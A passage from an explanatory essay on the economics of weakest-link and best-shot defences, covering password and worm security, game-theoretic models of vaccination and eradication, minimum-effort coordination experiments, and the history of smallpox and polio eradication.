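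Florêncio and Herley consider people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and have to share the money in it. Someone who knew about the password could easily get into the careless customer's account, but finding out costs more than the account is worth.

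The argument covers only attackers who want money and do not care whom they take it from. Florêncio and Herley accept that the weakest-link rule holds when an attacker is determined to break into a particular person's account. Herley (2016) similarly argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings, but not for defending two billion people against financially motivated crime.

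Several of these reasons do not hold for self-spreading code. Attackers are not scarce, because each infected machine becomes one. The worm's author writes it once and the victims' machines spread it, so a low success rate need not make it unprofitable. The author also does not have to know who is careless, since the worm can try everybody. A bank's fraud checks may stop the author from stealing money, but they do not stop the worm from copying itself. Some authors want fame or destruction rather than profit, which the model does not include.

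Total effort still matters against a worm, but for a different reason. A worm needs enough vulnerable machines to keep R above one. Suppose each infected machine tries a million random addresses before somebody cleans it, and one address in 100,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine. R is then 10. If owners patch 95% of the vulnerable machines, R falls to 0.5 and the worm dies out, which protects most of the owners who did nothing. But if infected machines stay online 100 times as long, R starts at 1,000 and the worm dies out only if owners patch more than 99.9% of the vulnerable machines, so careless owners can expect very little protection from the efforts of others.

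Variety in security flaws also protects people from worms. Florêncio and Herley argue that everyone can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways, because no single attack will then work on enough people. A worm usually exploits a particular flaw, so it can't infect machines that have only other flaws. This offers little protection where most people run the same operating system.

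The weakest-link rule can apply to worms inside an organisation. Many office networks have strong defences at the boundary but few between machines. A single infected laptop brought inside can then expose every unpatched machine behind the firewall, however well the other laptops are protected. Patching a machine gives it its own defence against a worm that gets past the boundary.

### How far a strong remedy can make up for a weak member

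A better remedy lowers the standard that the weakest member has to meet. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3, so 67% of each population must be immune for the disease to die out, and five countries vaccinate 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 72% of their people. If the vaccine works in 70% of recipients, immunity ranges from about 50% to 66.5%, and the disease can persist in all five countries. If one laboratory develops a vaccine that works in 95%, immunity in the weakest country rises to 68% and the disease dies out everywhere, even though no country vaccinates more people.

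This works only if the fifth country vaccinates at least 67% of its people. If it vaccinates 60%, even a perfect vaccine leaves too few people immune, and only higher coverage can close the gap. An inventor can still help raise coverage by making a vaccine that needs one dose instead of two or survives without refrigeration, because a weak health service can deliver it to more people. But no design can get the vaccine to people who refuse it or whom health workers cannot safely visit.

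Supplying the remedy does not need every country's help either. *A game theoretic approach identifies conditions that foster vaccine-rich to vaccine-poor country* models the donation of surplus COVID-19 vaccine, which can work without contributions from all countries. It contrasts this with preventive measures before vaccines existed, when a few lax countries were enough to spread the disease internationally. It also describes an earlier study of rich countries paying to control invasive species in poor ones. A few payers could do better than many in that study, because one or a few of them could eliminate the species alone. However, someone in the receiving country must still administer donated doses before they protect anyone.

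Automatic updates can bring the deployment of software patches much closer to best-shot. If machines install patches without waiting for their owners, the maker's work protects careless owners as well as careful ones. It does not protect machines too old to receive updates, or devices whose makers never provided a way to install them. A patch can even make those machines less safe, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

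How much any remedy helps depends on when it arrives. A vaccine for a new disease takes months at best, and until then countries have to rely on detection, containment and changes in behaviour. Computer worms can spread around the world in hours or less, so a patch has to be on most machines before the worm appears.

A strong remedy can also give other countries less reason to help the weakest one. If a cheap vaccine protects their own people almost completely, they may prefer to keep paying for it at home and leave the reservoir alone, even though the pathogen can still evolve there.

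## Will countries deciding separately defend themselves enough?

Countries choose their defences separately, but each country's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists predict the result by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no country gains by changing its own choice alone. Every country may still prefer another outcome that they could reach only by changing their choices together.

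In his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer found that the usual shortfall in public goods is much smaller under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and larger under best-shot. A country that cuts its contribution to a weakest-link good also cuts the amount it receives, so it cannot free ride on the others.

A game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer, which Brooks reproduces, shows this in its simplest form. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to contribute. Contributing costs a country 1, and each country gets a benefit of 2, but only if both contribute. The table gives A's net gain, then B's.

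| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by contributing if it expects B to contribute, and by holding back if it expects B to hold back. The same is true of B, which makes this an assurance game. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to contribute, and also for neither to contribute.

If the contributions add up instead, each one costs the contributor 3 and is worth 2 to each country, whatever the other does. If both contribute, each still gains 1, and a country that contributes alone still loses 1. The only change in the table is that a country that holds back while the other contributes now gains 2 instead of nothing. Each country therefore does better by holding back whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing, although each would gain 1 if both contributed. This kind of game is called a prisoners'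 dilemma.

Somebody has to enforce an agreement in a prisoners' dilemma, because a country that believes the other's promise has even more reason to break its own. In an assurance game, the countries only need to believe each other's promises. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, since nobody gains by shirking when the community's survival depends on everyone doing their duty.

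### The least willing country sets the level

Most defences come in degrees, and countries differ in how much they care about them. Varian covers both points with a model of two agents. Agent 1 puts in effort x1 at a cost of c1 per unit and values a working defence at v1. The probability P that the defence works depends on the smaller of the two efforts. Agent 1's expected net gain is therefore

v1 × P(min(x1, x2)) − c1 × x1,

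and agent 2's has the same form.

Each agent has a limit, the level of effort beyond which one more unit costs it more than the extra protection is worth, even if the other agent does at least as much. Up to that limit, each agent does best by matching the other, because doing less gives up protection worth having and doing more adds none. Every common level of effort from zero up to the lower of the two limits is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Both agents prefer the highest of these, and Varian considers it the natural one to expect. An agent's limit depends on its ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, so the agent with the lower ratio determines this highest level.

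To put figures on this, let effort run from 0 to 100% and let the chance that the defence works be P = 2x − x², which is 64% at an effort of 40%, 84% at 60% and 96% at 80%. Each country values a working defence at 10. The gain from a little more effort is then 10 × (2 − 2x) per unit, and a country with a cost of c stops where this equals c, which is at

x = 1 − c/20.

If two countries each have a cost of 8, each has a limit of 60%. This is also the best level for the two together, because doubling both the benefit and the cost leaves the calculation unchanged. The same is true of ten identical countries or 195. Varian showed that any number of identical agents can reach the optimum under the weakest-link rule.

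Under summation, with the same figures, total effort also stops at 60%, and one country can supply all of it. But the best total would be 80% for two countries and 96% for ten, because each unit of effort has to come from only one country but benefits all of them. The shortfall therefore grows with the size of the group. Both rules lead to the same 60%, so a small shortfall does not mean that the world is safe. The shortfall is smaller under weakest-link mainly because a higher level would require more effort from every country, which would not be worthwhile. Varian notes that, for this reason, the optimal chance of success is always lower under weakest-link than under summation.

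The result also depends on the countries being alike. If A's cost is 4 and B's is 12, the average is still 8 and the best joint level is still 60%. A would go up to 80% but B only to 40%, so 40% is the best they can reach separately. Moving to 60% would raise A's net gain from 4.8 to 6.0 and lower B's from 1.6 to 1.2. Together they would gain 0.8, but B has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer's corrected diagram, published in 1985, shows the same conflict. The efficient level lies between the two parties' limits, and in that range one can gain only at the other's expense. If B's cost were 20, its limit would be zero and A's effort would achieve nothing, unless A could build the equivalent of Brooks's inner dyke.

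Adding countries makes this worse. The best joint level depends on the average cost, but the level countries reach separately depends on the highest cost, and a larger group is more likely to include a country with a very high one. If each country's cost is drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 4 and 12, the best equilibrium level averages 53% for two countries, 44% for ten and 40% for 195, while the best joint level averages 60% regardless of the number of countries. Varian concludes that as the number of agents with unequal costs grows, systems become less reliable if reliability depends on the lowest effort, and more reliable if it depends on the sum of efforts.

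### Trust, timing and secrets

Even identical countries could get stuck at a low level, since every level up to 60% is an equilibrium for them. Varian shows that this problem disappears if the agents move one after the other and the second can see what the first has done. The country that goes first knows that the other will match it up to the other's limit, so it chooses 60% and both end up there. In the unequal pair, the first mover would choose 40%, whichever country it was, because moving in sequence selects the best equilibrium but doesn't raise the high-cost country's limit.

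Hirshleifer had used the same argument to justify expecting the best equilibrium. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, subjects behaved more as the theory predicts when they moved in turn than when they chose simultaneously.

The argument holds only if the first country's effort is visible and hard to reverse. Vaccination largely meets both conditions, because surveys can measure coverage and nobody can take back a child's immunity. Laboratory security meets them less well, because an outsider can hardly tell how carefully staff follow the rules, and a government can cut the inspectors' budget the next year.

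*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes a different way to deal with the lack of trust. Each party commits to a rule that bases its contribution on what the others contribute, rather than choosing a contribution directly. The rule that stands out for weakest-link games is to match the lowest contribution among the others. A country bound by this rule can offer a high level of defence without risking the expense of supplying it alone. This only works if the country cannot later escape its commitment, which is easier to ensure for a payment by computer than for a national vaccination programme.

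Countries may also not know one another's costs. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) analyses this case. Such uncertainty can stop prevention altogether, as it did with the two regions' cargo inspections, or only reduce it. Suppose, with the figures used above for Varian's model, that each country knows its own cost but thinks the other's is equally likely to be 4 or 12. A country with a cost of 12 still goes up to 40%. A country with a cost of 4 stops at 60% instead of 80%, because effort above 40% helps only if the other country also has a low cost, which is true half the time. Two low-cost countries would then each have a net gain of 6.0 instead of 6.4.

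Barbieri and Malueg find that talking before the parties choose their contributions can help, but may be useless if they cannot convey enough detail. They also find that everyone benefits when one party's costs are likely to be lower, because the others can safely contribute more.

### Protecting only if the neighbours do

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bomb was in a suitcase that was checked in at Malta and travelled through Frankfurt to London without being inspected at either airport. An airline that carefully screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

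*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this problem. Two parties each decide whether to pay for protection against a loss that can happen to them only once. Protection removes the direct risk, the chance that the loss starts with the party itself, but not the contagion risk, the chance that it comes from an unprotected neighbour.

If the loss is 100, the direct risk is 0.2, the contagion risk is 0.5 and protection costs 15, each party faces the following expected costs.

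| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 15 | 65 |
| Do not protect | 20 | 60 |

If the neighbour protects, the party can pay 15 or accept a 20% chance of losing 100, an expected cost of 20, so protecting costs less. If the neighbour does not protect, a protected party pays 15 and still has a 50% chance of losing 100, for an expected cost of 65. An unprotected party has an expected direct loss of 20, plus a 50% chance of a loss from its neighbour in the other 80% of cases, which adds 40 for a total of 60. Protecting now costs more than it saves, because half the time the party would suffer the loss through its neighbour anyway.

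This is an assurance game in which each party's expected cost is 15 if both protect and 60 if neither does. A party should protect if it thinks its neighbour is more than 50% likely to protect.

The kind of game depends on the cost of protection:

| Cost of protection | What each party does | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Protects whatever the neighbour does | No conflict |
| 10 to 20 | Protects if the neighbour does | Assurance game |
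| 20 to 60 | Never protects, though both would gain if both did | Prisoners' dilemma |
| Above 60 | Never protects, and both are right not to | No conflict |

If protection cost each of them 30, for example, both would be better off protecting, since each would otherwise expect to lose 60. But once one protects, the other can save 10 by not protecting. An assurance game among countries could therefore turn into a prisoners' dilemma if protection became more expensive.

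The incentive to protect also depends on whether the threat copies itself. A bomb can explode in only one place. When there are many airlines, a bag from any one of them is unlikely to reach a particular aircraft, so the total contagion risk stays about the same as the number of airlines grows. Kunreuther and Heal show that when a threat can spread from one unprotected machine to all the others, as a computer virus can, the incentive to protect falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines rises.

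With the same loss of 100 and direct risk of 0.2, protection is worth 20 to a party with no unprotected neighbours. If each unprotected neighbour adds a contagion risk of 0.1, protection is worth 18 with one unprotected neighbour, 7 with ten and 0.1 with fifty. In the airline version, where a contagion risk of 0.1 is shared among the other airlines, the value stays at about 18 with one, ten or fifty. A threat that copies itself can therefore leave a party with almost nothing to gain from protection when many others are unprotected.

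This conclusion holds only if the threat can get around the defence. For example, if two countries share an open land border and only one quarantines travellers at its airports, the disease can still reach that country by road. The model also suits an office network with little protection between machines.

Vaccination works differently. It protects a person against imported and local cases alike, so it is more valuable to someone whose neighbours are careless. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if everyone else has been vaccinated and people are the only source of the disease, the last person has no reason to get the vaccine. But if the vaccine is cheap and the risk is high, someone will want it when nobody else has it. In equilibrium, some people will therefore get vaccinated and others will not, even if they are all identical.

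Infection control in hospitals seems to follow the same pattern. The review *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use* describes a game-theoretic model of hospitals that exchange patients. In the model, without coordination, more hospitals free ride on the others' infection control as the network grows.

One disease can produce both kinds of game. Scabies is a mite infestation of the skin that spreads easily within a household. *Why does scabies persist despite effective treatment?* gives the conditions under which treating it is an assurance game. Each person must be better off joining in treatment than leaving it to the others, but worse off being treated alone than staying untreated, once the likely reinfestation is included. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person loses 10 by staying untreated, 6 by getting treatment and 7 by being reinfested. Anyone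 who is treated alone then loses 13, so it is better to wait for the others. If the price of treatment falls to 2, the loss from being treated alone is 9, and treatment is worthwhile even if nobody else in the household has it. But if so many people have been treated that the rest are fairly safe without it, the remaining problem is free riding.

### How a few can tip the rest

If each party's protection makes protection more worthwhile for the others, a few parties may be able to change what everyone does. Economists call this tipping. For example, suppose five jurisdictions each face a loss of 100, with a direct risk of 0.2 and a contagion risk of 0.1 from each unprotected neighbour. The value of protection to each depends on how many of the other four are unprotected.

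| Unprotected neighbours | Value of protection |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 18.0 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

If protection costs 15, no jurisdiction will be the first to pay for it. If one does, each of the others still has three unprotected neighbours and will not follow. But if two start together, protection is worth 16.2 to each of the other three, and they all join. The first two are then also better off than when nobody had protection. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that can bring this about the minimum critical coalition, and show that no other way of tipping the outcome is cheaper.

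Unequal costs can make tipping easier. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) give conditions under which one party's decision sets off a chain of others, which they call cascading. Suppose protection costs the five jurisdictions 14, 14.5, 16, 17.5 and 19. None of them protects at first, because protection is worth only 13.1 to each. If the lowest cost fell by 1, to 13, that jurisdiction would protect. Protection would then be worth 14.6 to the others, so the jurisdiction with a cost of 14.5 would join. That would raise the value to the rest to 16.2, then to 18 and finally to 20, which is enough to bring in each of them in turn.

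If the last jurisdiction's cost were 21, the cascade would stop at four jurisdictions. Those four would keep most of the benefit, since each would face a contagion risk of only 0.1. A holdout matters much more for eradication, which requires a coalition large or influential enough to bring in every country.

### When the last country has too little to gain

In his 2003 paper, Barrett examined whether Hirshleifer's hopeful result carries over to eradication. Vaccination complicates this, because a country that vaccinates more exports fewer cases, which gives its neighbours less reason to vaccinate.

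In an example based on his model, R0 is 3, so critical coverage is 67%. Vaccinating one person costs 1.8, including the harm from side effects. An unvaccinated person's expected loss is 3 a year if no one anywhere is vaccinated. This loss is proportional to the average of the unvaccinated shares of the population at home and abroad.

If other countries vaccinate 50% of their people, a country's cheapest choice is to vaccinate 65%. If the others vaccinate 60%, its cheapest choice is also 60%, so all countries vaccinating 60% is a Nash equilibrium. Barrett calls this control, meaning that governments act against the disease but it persists, here with R at 1.2. Vaccinations and infections together cost each country 1.56 per person every year. A country that went up to 67% alone would pay slightly more, because cases would keep arriving and it could never stop vaccinating.

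Eradication is the other equilibrium. If every country reaches 67% vaccination coverage, the disease disappears and vaccination can end, at a one-time cost of 1.2 per person. A country whose neighbours have all eliminated the disease would want to do the same, because in Barrett's model even the cheapest way of living with it would cost about 0.92 per person a year. Elimination would pay for itself within two years. In this case eradication is an assurance game, and all the countries prefer the same outcome.

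Barrett writes that countries will presumably try to coordinate on eradication when they all prefer it. Heijmans and Moura (2023), in *Pandemic Policy in a Global Game*, argue that even slight doubt can prevent such coordination. In their model, an effort to control a disease succeeds only if a large enough share of regions take part, and each region has slightly different information about the share needed. Each region therefore has to guess what the others believe, including what they think it believes.

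This doubt has its clearest effect on a region on the borderline between joining and holding back. It knows so little about what the others will do that any level of participation seems equally likely. Suppose success is worth 10 to each region and taking part costs 4. If half the regions must take part, the chance of success is 50% and the expected value is 5, so joining is worthwhile. If 70% must take part, the chance is 30% and the expected value is 3, so the regions hold back, even though each would gain 6 if they all joined. As the required share approaches 100%, regions hold back unless taking part costs them almost nothing. On this reasoning, the weakest-link rule does most to discourage free riding, but it also makes cooperation most vulnerable to doubt about what others will do.

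The objection seems stronger for a new outbreak than for eradication. In Heijmans and Moura's model, regions choose once and at the same time, as governments more or less had to in early 2020. An eradication campaign lasts for years, so governments can see who has joined and respond. They also know from the start that eradication requires every country with the disease to eliminate it.

Trust does not help, however, if the last country would rather keep the disease even after all the others have eliminated it. Barrett proves that such cases exist. If vaccinating a person cost 50 instead of 1.8 in the example, no country would vaccinate while the disease circulates, and each would lose 3 per person a year. Reaching critical coverage would have a one-time cost of 33 per person. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 3 a year for ever has a present value of 60, so every country would be better off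 if they all eliminated the disease.

But once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one would lose only 1 per person a year from it, mainly because no cases would arrive from abroad. The present value of that loss is 20, so the country will not spend 33 to avoid it. If the others expect this, eradication is not an equilibrium, however much they trust one another.

The last country with a disease may have a weaker incentive to eliminate it than it had at the start. Elimination there would free every other country from vaccination and the risk of imported cases, but the country counts only its own benefit, and other countries' success has already reduced its own risk. A country might therefore sincerely support eradication at the beginning and lose interest near the end, even if its government and costs haven't changed.

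In Barrett's model, a country pays for elimination once, while the disease causes harm every year. At a discount rate of 5%, the last country refuses only if elimination costs more than 20 times the annual harm from the disease. Refusal seems unlikely when the vaccine is cheap and the disease is deadly. It is more likely when the disease is mild, the population is hard to reach, or the government looks only a few years ahead. A real campaign also has to maintain coverage for years before anyone can safely stop, which raises the cost.

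*Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on the last stages of elimination, gives Ethiopia as an example of how national priorities differ. Smallpox there was mild, and famine was a much bigger problem. The paper also notes that individuals lose interest as the threat shrinks, and that people who refuse the vaccine make up a growing share of the unprotected.

Some weak links want to defend themselves but can't. Barrett (2007) observes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that countries in theory had no reason to free ride on smallpox eradication, but some lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease at home. A country without enough vaccinators or passable roads cannot reach critical coverage, however much it would gain from doing so.

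*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, lists four possible situations. Eradication may not be worth its cost to anyone, or it may be so valuable that each country eliminates the disease without waiting for the others. In between, elimination may be worthwhile for each country only if the others do it too, or the last country may refuse although the world would gain. According to the review, these two intermediate situations are the most likely.

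Suppose ten countries would each gain 5 from eradicating a disease, but none gains anything unless all ten eliminate it. Elimination costs nine of them 3 each. If it cost the tenth 4, all ten would come out ahead, and they would only have to convince one another that everyone would take part. But if it cost the tenth 8, perhaps because many of its people live in remote areas or a war zone, the tenth would lose 3 even if everyone took part. The other nine would still gain 2 each, and the world as a whole would gain 15, because the total benefit would be 50 and the total cost 35.

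The tenth country refuses, and would do so even if it were certain that the others would succeed. The other nine can foresee this, so they do not spend their 3 either. They forgo a combined gain of 18, six times what the tenth country would lose by taking part. The nine could easily compensate the tenth and still gain, but that requires an agreement, which the countries cannot reach by deciding separately.

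## What do people do in experiments where the worst performer sets the result?

In theory, a group whose result depends on its smallest contribution can settle at any level up to the limit of its least willing member. Economists have tested which level people reach in laboratory games played for real money.

In one of the first experiments, pairs of subjects free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as Harrison and Hirshleifer had expected. Even when partners chose at the same time, they got part of the way to the best outcome.

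### Pairs succeed and large groups fail

A year later, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tried much larger groups. In their minimum-effort game, all players choose a whole number from 1 to 7 at the same time, which stands for their effort. If a player chooses k and the lowest choice in the group is m, the player earns, in dollars,

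0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k.

Each player receives a fixed 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest choice, and pays 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If all 15 members of a group choose 7, each earns 0.6 + 1.4 − 0.7 = $1.30. If 14 choose 7 and one chooses 1, the 14 earn $0.10 each and the other earns $0.70. The players then learn that the lowest choice was 1. Anyone who expects the same again will earn the most by choosing 1 too, and if they all do, each earns $0.70.

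In all seven large groups, which had 14 to 16 people each, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third, according to Weber in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. By the tenth round, 72% of the players were choosing 1, as Brandts and Cooper (2004) report in *A Change Would Do You Good*. But 12 of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Pairs whose partners changed from round to round did worse.

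Weber combined these results with those of later experiments. The table shows the lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The collapse comes from players' doubts about one another rather than from free riding, since a player who chooses 1 while everyone else chooses 7 gives up 60 cents. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if any of them does not. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will do the same. In a pair, the partner has to be 50% likely to choose 7. If the others decide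 independently, each has to be 95% likely to choose 7 in a group of 15, and 99.6% likely in a group of 195. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another.

Hirshleifer therefore seems to have been right that the weakest-link rule leaves people little reason to free ride. His hopeful conclusion holds for pairs but fails in larger groups, because people fear that even one member will contribute little.

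A very small number of low choices can start the decline. Weber ran five groups of 12 for comparison with his main experiment. In the fourth round, only 13 of the 60 people chose 1, but four of the five groups had at least one of them, so the lowest choice in those groups was 1. Most of the others were still choosing 3 or more. By the last rounds, nearly everyone was choosing 1 or close to it.

### Growing a group from a small core

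Weber proposed that large firms manage to coordinate, though large groups in the laboratory never do, because most of the firms started small. He tested this with groups of 12 students. He cut each of van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs by 40 cents, so a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents. Two students began, and the others joined over 22 rounds, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and in three they had not.

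Nearly all the pairs reached 7 before anyone joined them. The table gives each session's lowest choice in the fourth round with all 12 players.

| How the group reached 12 | Lowest choice in each session |
|---|---|
| Grew, and newcomers knew its history | 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grew, and newcomers did not know its history | 1, 1, 1 |
| Started with 12 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

No group of 12 had held a minimum of 7 in earlier experiments. But four of the nine groups with informed newcomers still fell to a minimum of 1. With so few sessions, an advantage this large over the groups that started with 12 members would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

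Most of the falls in the minimum choice (24 of 34) came in a round when somebody joined. In one session the minimum tended to fall by one each time the group grew, until several members began to expect this and lowered their own choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four people each decide how fast their group should grow. All four went too fast at first, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7.

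### Bonuses, leaders and exclusion

Slow growth can't rescue a large group that has already settled at the bottom. Brandts and Cooper studied groups in that position. Four players, described as employees of a firm, each chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort in each of 30 rounds. With a bonus rate of B, each earned, in an experimental currency,

200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort.

For the first ten rounds, B was 6. If all four players gave 40 hours, each earned 240, only 40 more than if nobody gave any. A player who gave 40 hours when someone else gave none earned nothing. As Brandts and Cooper intended, most groups did badly, and the lowest effort was zero in 71% of cases.

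They then raised the bonus B from 6 to 8, 10 or 14. Coordination improved, but the larger increases worked no better than the smaller ones. This is surprising, because before raising effort a player should need each of the other three to be about 85% likely to join in if B is 8, but only 71% likely if B is 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase served mainly as a signal for everybody to move at once. When they later cut the bonus, in some groups back to 6, effort mostly stayed up. An increase that came after 20 rounds of failure instead of ten still helped, though less. Stopping and restarting the game with the bonus still at 6 did not help.

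The players in this experiment could see how much effort each member of the group had made. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper showed players only the lowest effort, and recovery became much less likely. Presumably a player who makes an extra effort needs the others to notice it, and they can't if they see only the minimum.

A leader who goes first can also send a signal. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) used van Huyck and colleagues' payoff formula with 108 participants at the University of Kent, mostly in groups of four that played ten rounds together. One player chose first, and the other three saw that choice and then chose simultaneously. In some games the leader was picked at random, and in others it was whoever acted first.

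When the leader chose 7, the followers chose 5.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for players in groups of four without a leader. Earnings rose much less because they depend on the lowest choice in the group. In the last round, players earned an average of 0.83 with a randomly chosen leader, 0.86 with a volunteer leader and 0.69 with no leader. They would have earned 1.30 if everyone had chosen 7. Players in groups of three without a leader earned 0.89, so adding a leader helped about as much as removing one person from the group.

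Cartwright and colleagues mostly blame the leaders, who chose 7 in only about a third of rounds. Each follower also had to guess what the other two would do, which made the task harder than that of the second player in Varian's theory, who sees everything that matters before choosing. A leader's speech also leaves followers guessing about each other. In an experiment that Cartwright and colleagues cite, a leader read out an appeal for high effort, and it worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

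Letting people choose whom they interacted with had a stronger effect. Strobel, Riedl and Rohde let players exclude others from their own circle, and players made the maximum effort even in groups of 24. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let groups merge and members leave, and most of their communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. Exclusion works like Brooks's inner dyke, because the excluded person's low effort no longer harms the others, but it cannot help with eradication.

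### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the minimum-effort game, any increase in the lowest choice helps. Eradication, by contrast, requires reaching a threshold, which nobody knows exactly because estimates of R0 are uncertain. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested how this kind of uncertainty affects people's choices, using 580 students in groups of ten.

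Each student in a group of ten had 20 tokens. Under the weakest-link rule, all ten lost €15 unless every member contributed at least 15 tokens. Under the summation rule, the group avoided the loss if its total reached 150. The first ten tokens cost a contributor 10 cents each and the next ten cost 50 cents each, while every token also paid 5 cents to each member. Contributing 15 tokens cost €3.50, of which the contributor got back €0.75 whatever the others did. A student under the weakest-link rule therefore risked €2.75 to avoid a loss of €15, which was worthwhile if there was more than an 18% chance that the other nine would do the same. Going from 1 to 7 in the minimum-effort game requires a much higher chance, 50%.

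For some groups the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens each under weakest-link, or from 100 to 200 in total under summation. Everyone played once without communication, then once in a new group whose ten members first made non-binding pledges about how much they would contribute. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
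|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

When people knew the threshold, they often failed the weakest-link game without pledges but almost always succeeded with them, even in groups of ten. Uncertainty about the threshold removed most of that gain. Narrowing its range to between 14 and 16 tokens per person raised the chance of success only to 46%. When the result depended on the group's total contribution, uncertainty made no statistically significant difference.

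Some of the fall under weakest-link was unavoidable, because a group in which everyone gave 15 tokens had only a 55% chance of meeting a threshold drawn from the wide range. The rest came from a few people who gave little or nothing. Average contributions barely changed, but 5% of students contributed nothing when there were pledges and an uncertain threshold. At that rate, about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least one such person. In the experiment, 40% of the groups had a member who gave fewer than ten tokens and so were certain to fail. Under summation, the other nine members could have made up the shortfall.

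Most students kept their promises, or came close. In the weakest-link experiment with a known threshold, 77% contributed exactly what they had pledged. In earlier summation experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, an uncertain threshold cut the success rate from 80% to 7%, and people contributed only about half of what they had pledged. Those students had played five practice rounds first, and Carlsson and colleagues suggest that they may have learned how others treated their pledges. Governments also have long experience with one another's pledges, so they may be less likely to keep their own than the students in the weakest-link experiment were.

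### From students to governments

The laboratory game is harsher than most real defence, so the outlook for some 200 governments is not as hopeless as their number alone would suggest, given what happens to groups of eight. A student gets nothing for making more effort than the worst performer, whereas a country's vaccinations protect its own people, so governments have less reason to cut their effort to match the weakest one. The experiments are a better guide to the last stage of eradication, which depends on the last few countries.

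Governments have some advantages over laboratory players. They can talk, watch one another for years, and decide at different times. If 190 of 195 countries have already eliminated a disease, the remaining five only have to worry about one another and about whether the 190 will keep it out. Their situation is closer to Weber's growing groups with informed newcomers than to van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. But the five still have to coordinate, and groups of that size often fail to do so in the laboratory.

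The biggest difference is that the students in each of these groups faced the same costs, so they all did best if everyone made the effort. Pledges, leaders and a history of success work by removing doubt about what the others will do, so they would not persuade a country that would lose by taking part even if every other country took part too.

A bonus could persuade a country to raise its effort even if it would otherwise lose by doing so, but the bonus would have to cover that loss. Brandts and Cooper's small bonus increases worked because their players already stood to gain from raising their effort together. Carlsson and colleagues also used identical players, but they suggest that unequal groups may need payments between members even when everyone knows the threshold.

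## What did eradicating smallpox take, and why has polio persisted?

The world has eradicated only two diseases: smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle. Health workers ended the spread of smallpox in October 1977, less than eleven years after the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it. The polio campaign began in 1988 with a deadline of 2000, but the virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in late 2026. Each campaign could succeed only if every country eliminated the disease. The last countries with smallpox managed this, but Afghanistan and Pakistan have not yet eliminated polio.

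### A bargain that few wanted to pay for

In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox to the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body. The Assembly agreed a year later but provided very little money. In 1966 it approved, by a margin of two votes, a special budget of $2.4 million for the first year of an intensified campaign. Many delegates doubted that eradication was possible, because WHO's much larger campaign against malaria was failing.

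*Eradication versus control* puts smallpox deaths in 1967 at 1.5 to 2 million, all in developing countries. Several of those countries had tried to eliminate the disease on their own and failed because they lacked the technical and managerial expertise. They had a strong financial incentive to succeed. India, for example, gained about $150 million a year from eradication, and eliminating the disease there cost only about $17 million more than controlling it.

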